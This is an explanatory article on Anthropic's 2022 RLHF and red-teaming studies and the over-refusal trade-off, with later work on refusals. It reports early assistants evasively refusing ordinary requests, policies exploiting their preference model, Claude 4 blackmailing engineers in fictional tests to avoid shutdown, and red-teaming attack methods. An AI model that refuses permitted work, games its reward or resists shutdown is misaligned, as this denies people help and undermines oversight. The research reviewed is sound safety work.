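# Anthropic's 2022 RLHF and red-teaming papers and the HH-RLHF dataset

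## How did Anthropic train its 2022 assistant, and what did it gain from scale?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, in January 2021. In 2022, before it had released any product, Anthropic published two papers about making chat assistants behave well. The April paper described how it trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless by asking people to choose between the assistant's answers. The August paper described how paid workers tried to make such assistants misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. Anthropic publicly released the data behind both papers as the HH-RLHF dataset.

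A language model learns to predict the next piece of text on web pages and in books, which does not automatically make it a good assistant. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already set Anthropic's aim by defining an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a real attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest system gives accurate information and does not overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless system avoids offensive content and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues admitted that these criteria are vague and sometimes conflict. Their simplest method was to place a prompt of about 4,600 words before the user's message, containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant.

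Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model rather than just prompting it. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The original model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and later on text summarization, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues recount in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

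Google and OpenAI both published similar work a few months before Anthropic. Google's LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) was a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Google's workers rated answers one at a time, and the company used the ratings to train filters that removed unsafe candidates and ranked the rest, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) did use RLHF, but only after a stage in which the model imitated answers written by hired labelers. Its reward models had at most 6 billion parameters, and during training OpenAI put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped the imitation stage, collected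 separate comparisons for harmlessness, trained preference models of up to 52 billion parameters and kept retraining on fresh comparisons. They also measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

### Building the assistant

The pipeline began with a 52-billion-parameter language model and a prompt of the kind Askell's team had written. A prompt uses part of the model's limited input and requires extra computation every time, so Anthropic trained the model to behave as if the prompt were present, a step called context distillation. The researchers put the prompt before ordinary text, recorded the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt. They did this by minimising the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero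 when they match.

Training the model on the text of the prompt would have had a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list only learns that such lists are common.

Paid crowdworkers then chatted with the distilled model. At each turn they saw two answers and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* answer. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

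These choices trained the preference model, which reads a conversation and gives the final answer a single score, r. It too began as a language model. Before it saw any of the workers' choices it practised on public data that carries a rough verdict on quality, from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Its scores translate into predicted choices through this formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

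If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that workers will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A two-point gap raises this to 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Anthropic also reported results as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. One point of preference score equals about 174 Elo points.

Bai and colleagues compared the preference models' predicted percentages with people's real choices. The predictions matched very closely for models trained only on helpfulness data, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

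Reinforcement learning came last. The model in training, now called the policy, received a conversation ending in a human message and wrote one reply, usually of at most 128 tokens. The preference model scored the reply, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update, made high-scoring replies more likely. About 137,000 of the conversations came from the workers' data, and a language model invented another 369,000 opening requests in the same style. The full reward was

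r_total = r_PM − 0.001 × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where r_PM is the preference model's score and the KL term charges the policy for drifting from the model it started as. The charge was tiny. KL typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below a tenth of a point, or roughly 17 Elo. The authors suspected that they could have left it out.

### What larger models gained

Anthropic ran the whole procedure at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger preference models predicted workers' choices better, and so did models with more comparisons to learn from, but the improvement was slow. For the helpfulness data Bai and colleagues fitted this rule:

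Accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, ten times the data adds about 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and ten times the parameters about 1.6. If it is base 10, the gains are 1.5 and 0.7. Either way, a tenfold increase in data raises accuracy about twice as much as a tenfold increase in model size. The rule probably does not carry over to other data. When the team trained preference models on an existing set of summary comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple trend fitted.

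Bai and colleagues also tested for an "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that many feared would result from training a model to behave well. On seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, the small models' scores fell after RLHF. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every benchmark except the trivia quiz TriviaQA when they saw only the question (the "zero-shot" setting), and they scored about the same as before when they first saw worked examples. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment training compromises ability was "an almost-categorical no", at least for large models.

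That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Nearly all the comparisons involved text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the preference models had learned to judge writing quite unlike that of the small policies. This mismatch may explain some of the small models' losses. The team's multiple-choice format, which spelled out the options, also tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores drop after RLHF on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models gained. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning. The absence of a performance loss at 52 billion parameters is therefore a finding about one training method and one set of tests.

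Programming gave a cleaner check because the workers' conversations contained hardly any code. The team took models that had trained further on Python, applied the usual RLHF, and tested them on HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model must complete short functions so that they run correctly. RLHF made small models worse and large ones better. Because RLHF narrows the range of a model's outputs, which can distort such comparisons, the team also searched over sampling settings, and the largest model still showed a gain. But the gain was modest, and a plain prompt with a couple of coding examples improved the same base model more than RLHF had. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code. Perhaps RLHF mostly made the models better at recognising a request for help, which a prompt can do as well.

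Human judges were poor at telling the largest models apart. In the prompt experiments by Askell and colleagues, Elo scores rose steadily from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 52 billion. The researchers did not think the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the plateau to the workers, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

### How far to trust the preference model

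A preference model stands in for human judgment, and reinforcement learning rewards any answer that scores well, whether or not it deserves to. For example, Anthropic's preference model scored a confident account of US presidential elections that contained wrong numbers much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance.

To see how soon this becomes a problem in training, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the policy against one and used the other only to check it. Both scores should rise together if the policy is really improving, and they did for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model's score rose above the checking model's, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the model that rewarded it. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. The test can miss some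 exploitation, because two models that learn from the same workers may share the same flaws.

When human workers compared snapshots of the final assistant from different points in training, the Elo gains were well below what the preference model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the predictions were based on single replies to existing conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the models.

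In the same experiments, the preference score rose in a nearly straight line against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy through much of training, so a policy that had gained twice as much reward had moved about four times as far in KL. The researchers explained this by considering a small change δ in the policy. KL is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it is at a minimum there and grows as δ² nearby. Nobody had optimised the starting model for reward, so reward is at neither a maximum nor a minimum there and grows in proportion to δ, and therefore to √KL. If this explanation is right, most of RLHF happens close to the original model. The researchers also guessed, more speculatively, that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL.

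The straight line describes the preference model's score, though, and the open question was what happens to the quality behind it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to measure that without paying for huge numbers of human labels. They let one large reward model play the part of the humans and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices and then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, eventually in a rough line against √KL as at Anthropic. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for √KL, they fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning as

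R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α sets the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation eats them. More comparisons and larger proxies both gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not: in their setup it acted like stopping early, with no higher gold score at a given KL, although they warn that other settings might change this. On that evidence Anthropic lost little by keeping its penalty near zero. The harder problem is knowing when to stop.

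Overoptimization also occurs without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The same curve fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as that curve, so the exact shape is still uncertain.

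The newest of these studies ties the stopping point to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible answer as having a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

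where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is small, the limit rises as √K, which is the kind of ceiling that Anthropic's researchers had guessed at. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimisation has nothing left to extract.

Aouad and colleagues' experiments support the part of the law about data. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the choices, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy, where a plain logarithm fitted almost as well). Taken at face value, and ignoring p, the law means that increasing the comparisons from 44,000 to 440,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 10%. However, the labels were synthetic, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead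 of training a policy. Their KL budgets also do not transfer directly to Anthropic's runs, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several answers.

### Fresh comparisons every week

Anthropic's 2022 remedy for over-optimisation departed from the 2026 theory's assumption that someone chooses which answers to compare without knowing which are good. Anthropic's preference models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. So Bai and colleagues had workers compare answers from their best current policy, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new preference model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They called it "online" training, though each round trained new models instead of updating the old ones. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers more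 alike, they kept several versions in use at once to preserve some variety.

The new comparisons were between better answers, which made them harder to predict because two good answers are more difficult to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The final preference model correctly predicted 74% of choices in the original "base" data from the distilled model, 70% in the data collected with rejection sampling, and 67% in the online data. In rejection sampling, the system writes several answers (usually 16) and shows only those that the preference model scores highest.

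Workers clearly preferred the online assistant to its predecessor, but the online assistant had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with otherwise identical settings, one on about 44,000 base comparisons and the other on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

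This rules out the quantity of data as the explanation. It does not isolate the effect of weekly updates, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The paper also notes that the quality of its workers probably rose over the project, which would favour the later batches. The safest reading is that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number between worse ones. It is less certain how much of that benefit comes from repeating the loop, and Aouad and colleagues list adaptive data collection among the extensions their theory still needs.

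### The comparison with human writers

In a final test, Anthropic hired professional writers to write example conversations between a person and an ideal assistant. For each conversation, the researchers removed the writer's final answer and had the assistant generate 17 of its own. They chose the answer with the median preference score, to avoid selecting the best one, and asked crowdworkers to choose between it and the writer's answer. The workers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's answers to the writers' about 56% of the time, an advantage of roughly 40 Elo points. They preferred the answers of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time, which is surprising because that version usually won on helpfulness.

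Bai and colleagues gave the win little weight. Many of the writers' questions struck them as "softball questions", broad and common enough for a model to do well on, and few resembled requests that would be of practical use to someone. The assistant did less well in their own probing. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. The researcher objected, and it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

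Anthropic's researchers worried more about subtle mistakes. In one exchange about the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant made small errors that most readers would miss without a reference book. Workers who miss an error cannot mark it down, so the preference model does not learn to penalise it and the policy is not trained to avoid it. The researchers therefore doubted that human feedback was the right way to train a model to be honest.

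## Why did helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and how did Constitutional AI respond?

An assistant that carries out every request will help with harmful ones, such as planning a bank robbery. Refusing every request would prevent this but make the assistant useless. Bai and colleagues expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict, and they measured how strongly they did in both the preference models and the assistants.

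### How strong the conflict was

Anthropic built eleven training sets for its preference models, ranging from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. Every set held 42,000 comparisons, so only the mixture changed. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. Because the model picks one of two answers, a model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%. A much lower score means that the model had learned to prefer the more harmful answer. This would be expected if helpfulness workers mostly reward answers that do what the user asked, since on a red-team prompt those are usually the harmful ones.

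Models trained on a mixture learned both lessons, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. The researchers also kept all the data and changed how much each kind counted in training:

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ × L_harmlessness

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and λ is the weight on harmlessness. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. The paper elsewhere gives the same figures as a rise in error rate, so they are presumably percentage points. The average over both tests was best when λ was 2 or 3, which partly made up for having fewer harmlessness comparisons.

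Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model has to work out whether a request is reasonable or harmful and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Adding comparisons of text summaries to the training data did not reduce large models' accuracy on either task, so the conflict does not seem to come from teaching one model too many things.

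The assistants showed the same conflict. Those trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team. Training for harmlessness as well made assistants much less harmful, but workers who judged helpfulness alone preferred the helpful-only models.

### Why early assistants recommended therapy

Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. They told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

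They based this partly on the preference scores. On red-team prompts, the trained assistant's scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the harmlessness data. On ordinary requests, its scores were well within the range of the helpfulness data, with room to improve. This is fairly intuitive, because "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and an assistant can learn to say it as soon as it can recognise a harmful request, while being helpful takes much more skill.

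More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved this. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful answer, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it.

Red-team workers always picked the *more harmful* answer, so their conversations tended to get worse with every turn. After the opening exchange, the data rarely included a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, so the models could learn what to avoid but not what to do instead. The weekly rounds of new comparisons did not help, because they covered only helpfulness. Of about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, all but 2,000 came from the project's first and weakest assistant.

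Anthropic collected the data this way to explore fully how badly the models could behave. In early trials, workers had also found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful answer, and they made mistakes.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The final assistant still avoided some questions. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was just an AI with no opinion on beauty. By adjusting the balance, the researchers could produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged.

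Anthropic's researchers also tried a filter that could make harmlessness training unnecessary. It flagged prompts whose internal representations in the model were far from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without seeing any harmful examples, the best version ranked a random harmful prompt as more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. Ten harmful examples raised this to 94% for the largest model. But such a filter only decides which requests to refuse, so it doesn't improve the refusals themselves.

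### Inherent, or an accident of the data?

Some of the conflict would remain no matter how the data was collected. If someone asks how to make anthrax, for example, an answer that fulfils the request is dangerous.

Much of what Anthropic measured is a weaker conflict than that, though. The two test sets contained different requests, and complying was right for nearly all of one set but wrong for much of the other. A model that could tell the requests apart could in principle do well on both. The improvement with model size fits this explanation. Safety can also hardly require recommending therapy to someone who is mildly annoyed, since that protects nobody.

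Bai and colleagues blamed the conflict "partly" on how they had collected their data, but they also expected some of it to be real, with caution reducing performance at the margin. A clean test would repeat the harmlessness comparisons with workers choosing the best answer, and change nothing else. The researchers planned to collect such data and advised others to do the same. Anthropic's next paper on the subject used a different approach.

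### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al.) replaced human judgments of harm with a model's judgments, guided by short written principles. The goal was an assistant that still declined harmful requests but always engaged and explained why.

Training began by giving red-team prompts to a helpful-only assistant. In one example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant complied by naming an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. They repeated this critique and revision four times per prompt, drawing one of sixteen principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a language model on the revised answers and on the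 helpful-only assistant's answers to ordinary requests.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores. The team kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. The team gave another language model the conversation, both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the training label. In a variant, the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then always close to 0% or 100%, and training on these labels produced extreme answers, so the team limited the probabilities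 to between 40% and 60%.

The researchers then followed the April procedure, training one preference model on both the human helpfulness comparisons and the new harmlessness comparisons.

| Part of the training | April 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | Human choices | Human choices (135,296) |
| Harmlessness comparisons | Human choices (about 44,000) | A model's choices, following written principles (182,831) |
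| Red-team prompts for the comparisons | Written by crowdworkers | 42,496 written by crowdworkers, 140,335 by a language model |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Context-distilled model | Model fine-tuned on revised answers |
| Preference model and reinforcement learning | Trained on comparisons, then used as the reward | Same method |

Constitutional AI removed only the human labels for harm. People still supplied every helpfulness label, the original red-team attacks, the principles, and the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and judge.

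### How well it worked

Crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots. By Elo score, the fully trained constitutional models were significantly more harmless than the models trained on human feedback, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. They were also "virtually never evasive". The version whose judge reasoned step by step was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The model fine-tuned only on revisions was more harmful and less helpful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

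However, Anthropic had now told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant had learned from labels that rewarded evasion, so it now lost points for being evasive. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that it explains why the helpful-only and the helpful-and-harmless models scored much closer together on harmlessness than in April. The workers also now came from the data company Surge AI rather than Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The Elo scores therefore show that people preferred the new way of declining, but are weaker evidence that the new assistant did less harm.

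The paper is also inconsistent about how the earlier workers labelled answers. Its main text says they chose the more harmless answer, while a footnote and the April paper say they chose the more harmful one. Either method could reward evasion, because an evasive answer paired with a harmful one is treated as the example of good behaviour.

A separate test measured harm without relying on the evaluators' preferences about refusals. A model trained to predict red-teamers' harm ratings of conversations, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored the assistants' answers to 64 attack prompts. The helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training. The constitutional assistants became less harmful, but so did the assistant trained on human labels.

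Over-optimisation also returned in a new form. Constitutional models trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, and was much quicker than collecting new labels.

Evasive answers nearly disappeared, which is good evidence that the training signal caused the flat refusals and that harmlessness didn't require them. This doesn't show that the training signal caused the whole conflict, and the paper's plots still show a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

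### Two reward models at Meta

Meta dealt with the conflict by splitting the reward. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly available models, cites Anthropic's April finding that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, and argues that this makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. A single model would also have to learn to tell hostile prompts from safe ones. Meta therefore trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and combined them by a rule:

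- use the safety score if the prompt carries a tag for possible risk, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

At that threshold the safety model caught 55% of unsafe answers in Meta's tests, and 89% of the answers it flagged really were unsafe.

Meta also had its workers choose the safest answer, the reverse of Anthropic's instruction. Under its guidelines, a good reply would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, then add further information if possible, which is close to the hostage negotiator's approach.

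Meta held about 900,000 helpfulness examples constant and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved greatly, and the average helpfulness score, from Meta's own reward model, stayed level. Needless refusals of ordinary requests were rare, at about 0.05%, but became more common as safety data increased. They were much more frequent on a set of 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

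Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested this weakness more widely with 250 safe questions written to resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of them with Meta's original standing instructions and 14% without them. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 6.4%. A Mistral model refused fewer than 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests in a comparison set of unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were over-sensitive to certain words. Their questions were deliberately tricky, so these percentages do not contradict Meta's 0.05% on ordinary requests, but they do show that a model can fail on particular kinds of question while its average stays stable.

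The trade-off persists in newer models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures needless refusals and harmful compliance together, since a model can improve on one by getting worse on the other. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found this pattern in existing safety methods for models that reason before answering. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D refused most harmful requests but also refused many more harmless ones. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though in some settings it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests.

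### Rewarding a better refusal

Other researchers have concentrated on what a model says when it declines. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. OpenAI's version, used in GPT-5, is the most fully documented. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier training was wrong to teach models to guess the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details when a question about igniting fireworks material sounded like a technical exercise, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

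Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

As an illustration, suppose a fully compliant but dangerous answer has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, for an overall score of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 scores 0.1, while a refusal that gives a reason and offers a useful alternative might have h = 0.6 and score 0.6. Helpfulness includes this indirect kind of help, so the model can raise its score by declining well. By contrast, in Anthropic's 2022 data, a flat refusal already scored close to the best available.

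To test the change, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards safety advice and alternatives.

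The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 2,000 pairs of answers. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Changing the reward had made the model more useful with no measured loss of safety, which supports the view that developers had created some of the conflict themselves. Some conflict remained, since GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks figures even when the request was worded innocently, and a licensed technician might have had good reason to want them.

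### From principles to reasons

Anthropic has kept the idea of a constitution but changed its form. The 2022 principles were short instructions that the researchers chose in a fairly ad hoc way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. The document is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) contrasts the document's reliance on judgment in each situation with the explicit principles and guardrails of the earlier constitution.

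*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence for this approach, though it studied a different kind of failure. It examined why Claude 4, released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Most of the model's harmlessness training had used ordinary chat data, with no examples of tool use. That had been enough for chatbots, but the good behaviour did not carry over to agents acting on their own.

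The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised *users* on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The most important part of making this dataset was a step from 2022, in which a model reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

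In 2022, Bai and colleagues regretted that their data lacked examples of good replies to harmful requests. Kutasov and colleagues went further, finding that good examples did fairly little unless they came with reasons. But their tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, and did not count needless refusals, so they don't show whether teaching reasons also makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests.

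## How hard were the models to red-team, and what did the study change?

The assistants in the April paper learned what to avoid from workers who had attacked an earlier assistant. On 22 August 2022 Anthropic published a detailed account of those attacks, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers also tested whether size and safety training make a model harder to break.

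### How the attacks worked

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from an assistant. The instructions told them to "make the AI behave badly" and offered a few example topics. For each attempt, the worker wrote a short plan, then talked with the assistant for about four turns. As in the April paper, workers picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn, which doubled their chances of catching a bad one. Ganguli and colleagues considered "harmful" a complex and subjective term, so they left it undefined and workers used their own judgment.

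Workers did not know which of twelve models they faced. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- a prompted model, using the fourteen example conversations from Askell's team;
- a rejection sampling model, which showed the worker the preference model's top two of sixteen answers from the prompted model;
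- an RLHF model, trained to score well with the same preference model.

The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attempts, because attacks on it supplied the preference model's training data. The other eleven models received about 1,150 to 3,100 each.

The researchers measured success in two ways. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and workers considered about 35% of their attempts successful. The preference model also scored each of the assistant's answers, and the researchers called the lowest score in a conversation its harmlessness score, with lower meaning more harmful. The two measures generally agreed, but conversations with the same success rating varied widely in harmlessness score.

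| Model type | Workers' own ratings | Lowest harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend with size | Flat |
| Prompted | About as easy to attack as plain | Flat, and worse than plain at 52 billion parameters |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Flat, with strong scores at every size |
| RLHF | No clear trend with size | Improved with size, matching rejection sampling at 52 billion |

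The researchers were surprised that the prompt didn't make models harder to red-team, since Askell's team had found that it made them less toxic. That earlier test used a fixed list of prompts, and Ganguli and colleagues suspected that people who adapt during a conversation are better at drawing out harmful answers. Rejection sampling worked best, but largely because the models gave evasive answers. Even the safest models produced many harmful answers.

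### Did larger RLHF models really resist better?

The paper's abstract describes RLHF models as "increasingly difficult to red team as they scale" but does not mention that only one of the two measures showed this. Anthropic's September 2022 policy memo, also titled *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, repeats the claim and supports it with only the harmlessness score.

That score is a questionable measure of these models because Anthropic had trained them to maximise it. A larger model is presumably better at learning what raises the score, so its score could rise with size even if people found it no harder to break. The April paper had already found that human workers saw smaller gains than the preference model predicted. Optimising for the score does not always produce a trend with size, though. Results for rejection sampling, which used the same scores, stayed flat, perhaps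 because picking the best of sixteen answers already worked well for the smallest model.

The workers' ratings were too noisy to settle the matter. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 transcripts, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker on the five-point scale was 0.32, measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

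Noise alone is a weak explanation for the missing trend with model size. Each average came from more than a thousand attempts, and the same ratings showed that models using rejection sampling were hard to attack, so a large effect of size should have shown up too. A modest effect could still be hidden, particularly if workers facing a resistant model counted small concessions as successes.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much better at it than others, which could have distorted the results. To check, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline for skill and adjusted for the recruitment platform and for how harmful the worker's written plan was. The main results held, which largely answers the objection that the better attackers happened to be assigned the weaker models. But fifty other prolific workers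 might have found different weaknesses, and the adjusted harmlessness scores still come from the model whose scores the RLHF assistants were trained to raise.

Later work partly supports the claim. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, using methods that imitate human attackers. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target outscored the attacker on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that a more capable model should be harder for the same people to break. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their test scores predicted, which the researchers attributed to heavy safety tuning.

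How hard a model is to red-team also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Within one model family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters increased the computation needed about twentyfold for an attack that uses the model's internal workings to search for weaknesses. For ready-made templates, which take little computation, the increase was less than threefold, and with ten tries they still succeeded on 94% of test requests to the larger model. These models are much smaller than Anthropic's largest, but the results show why a claim that a model is "harder to red-team" should describe the attacker.

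### What the workers found and what they missed

Reviewers tagged the same 1,000 transcripts by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, possibly because the harm is subtler. The tag "other" was also common, which suggests that the list of twenty topics left out a lot.

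The researchers also mapped all the transcripts by similarity, using the largest prompted model's internal representations. The map showed small clusters they had not expected, including clever attempts to obtain misinformation. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and some of the addresses the assistant supplied were invented.

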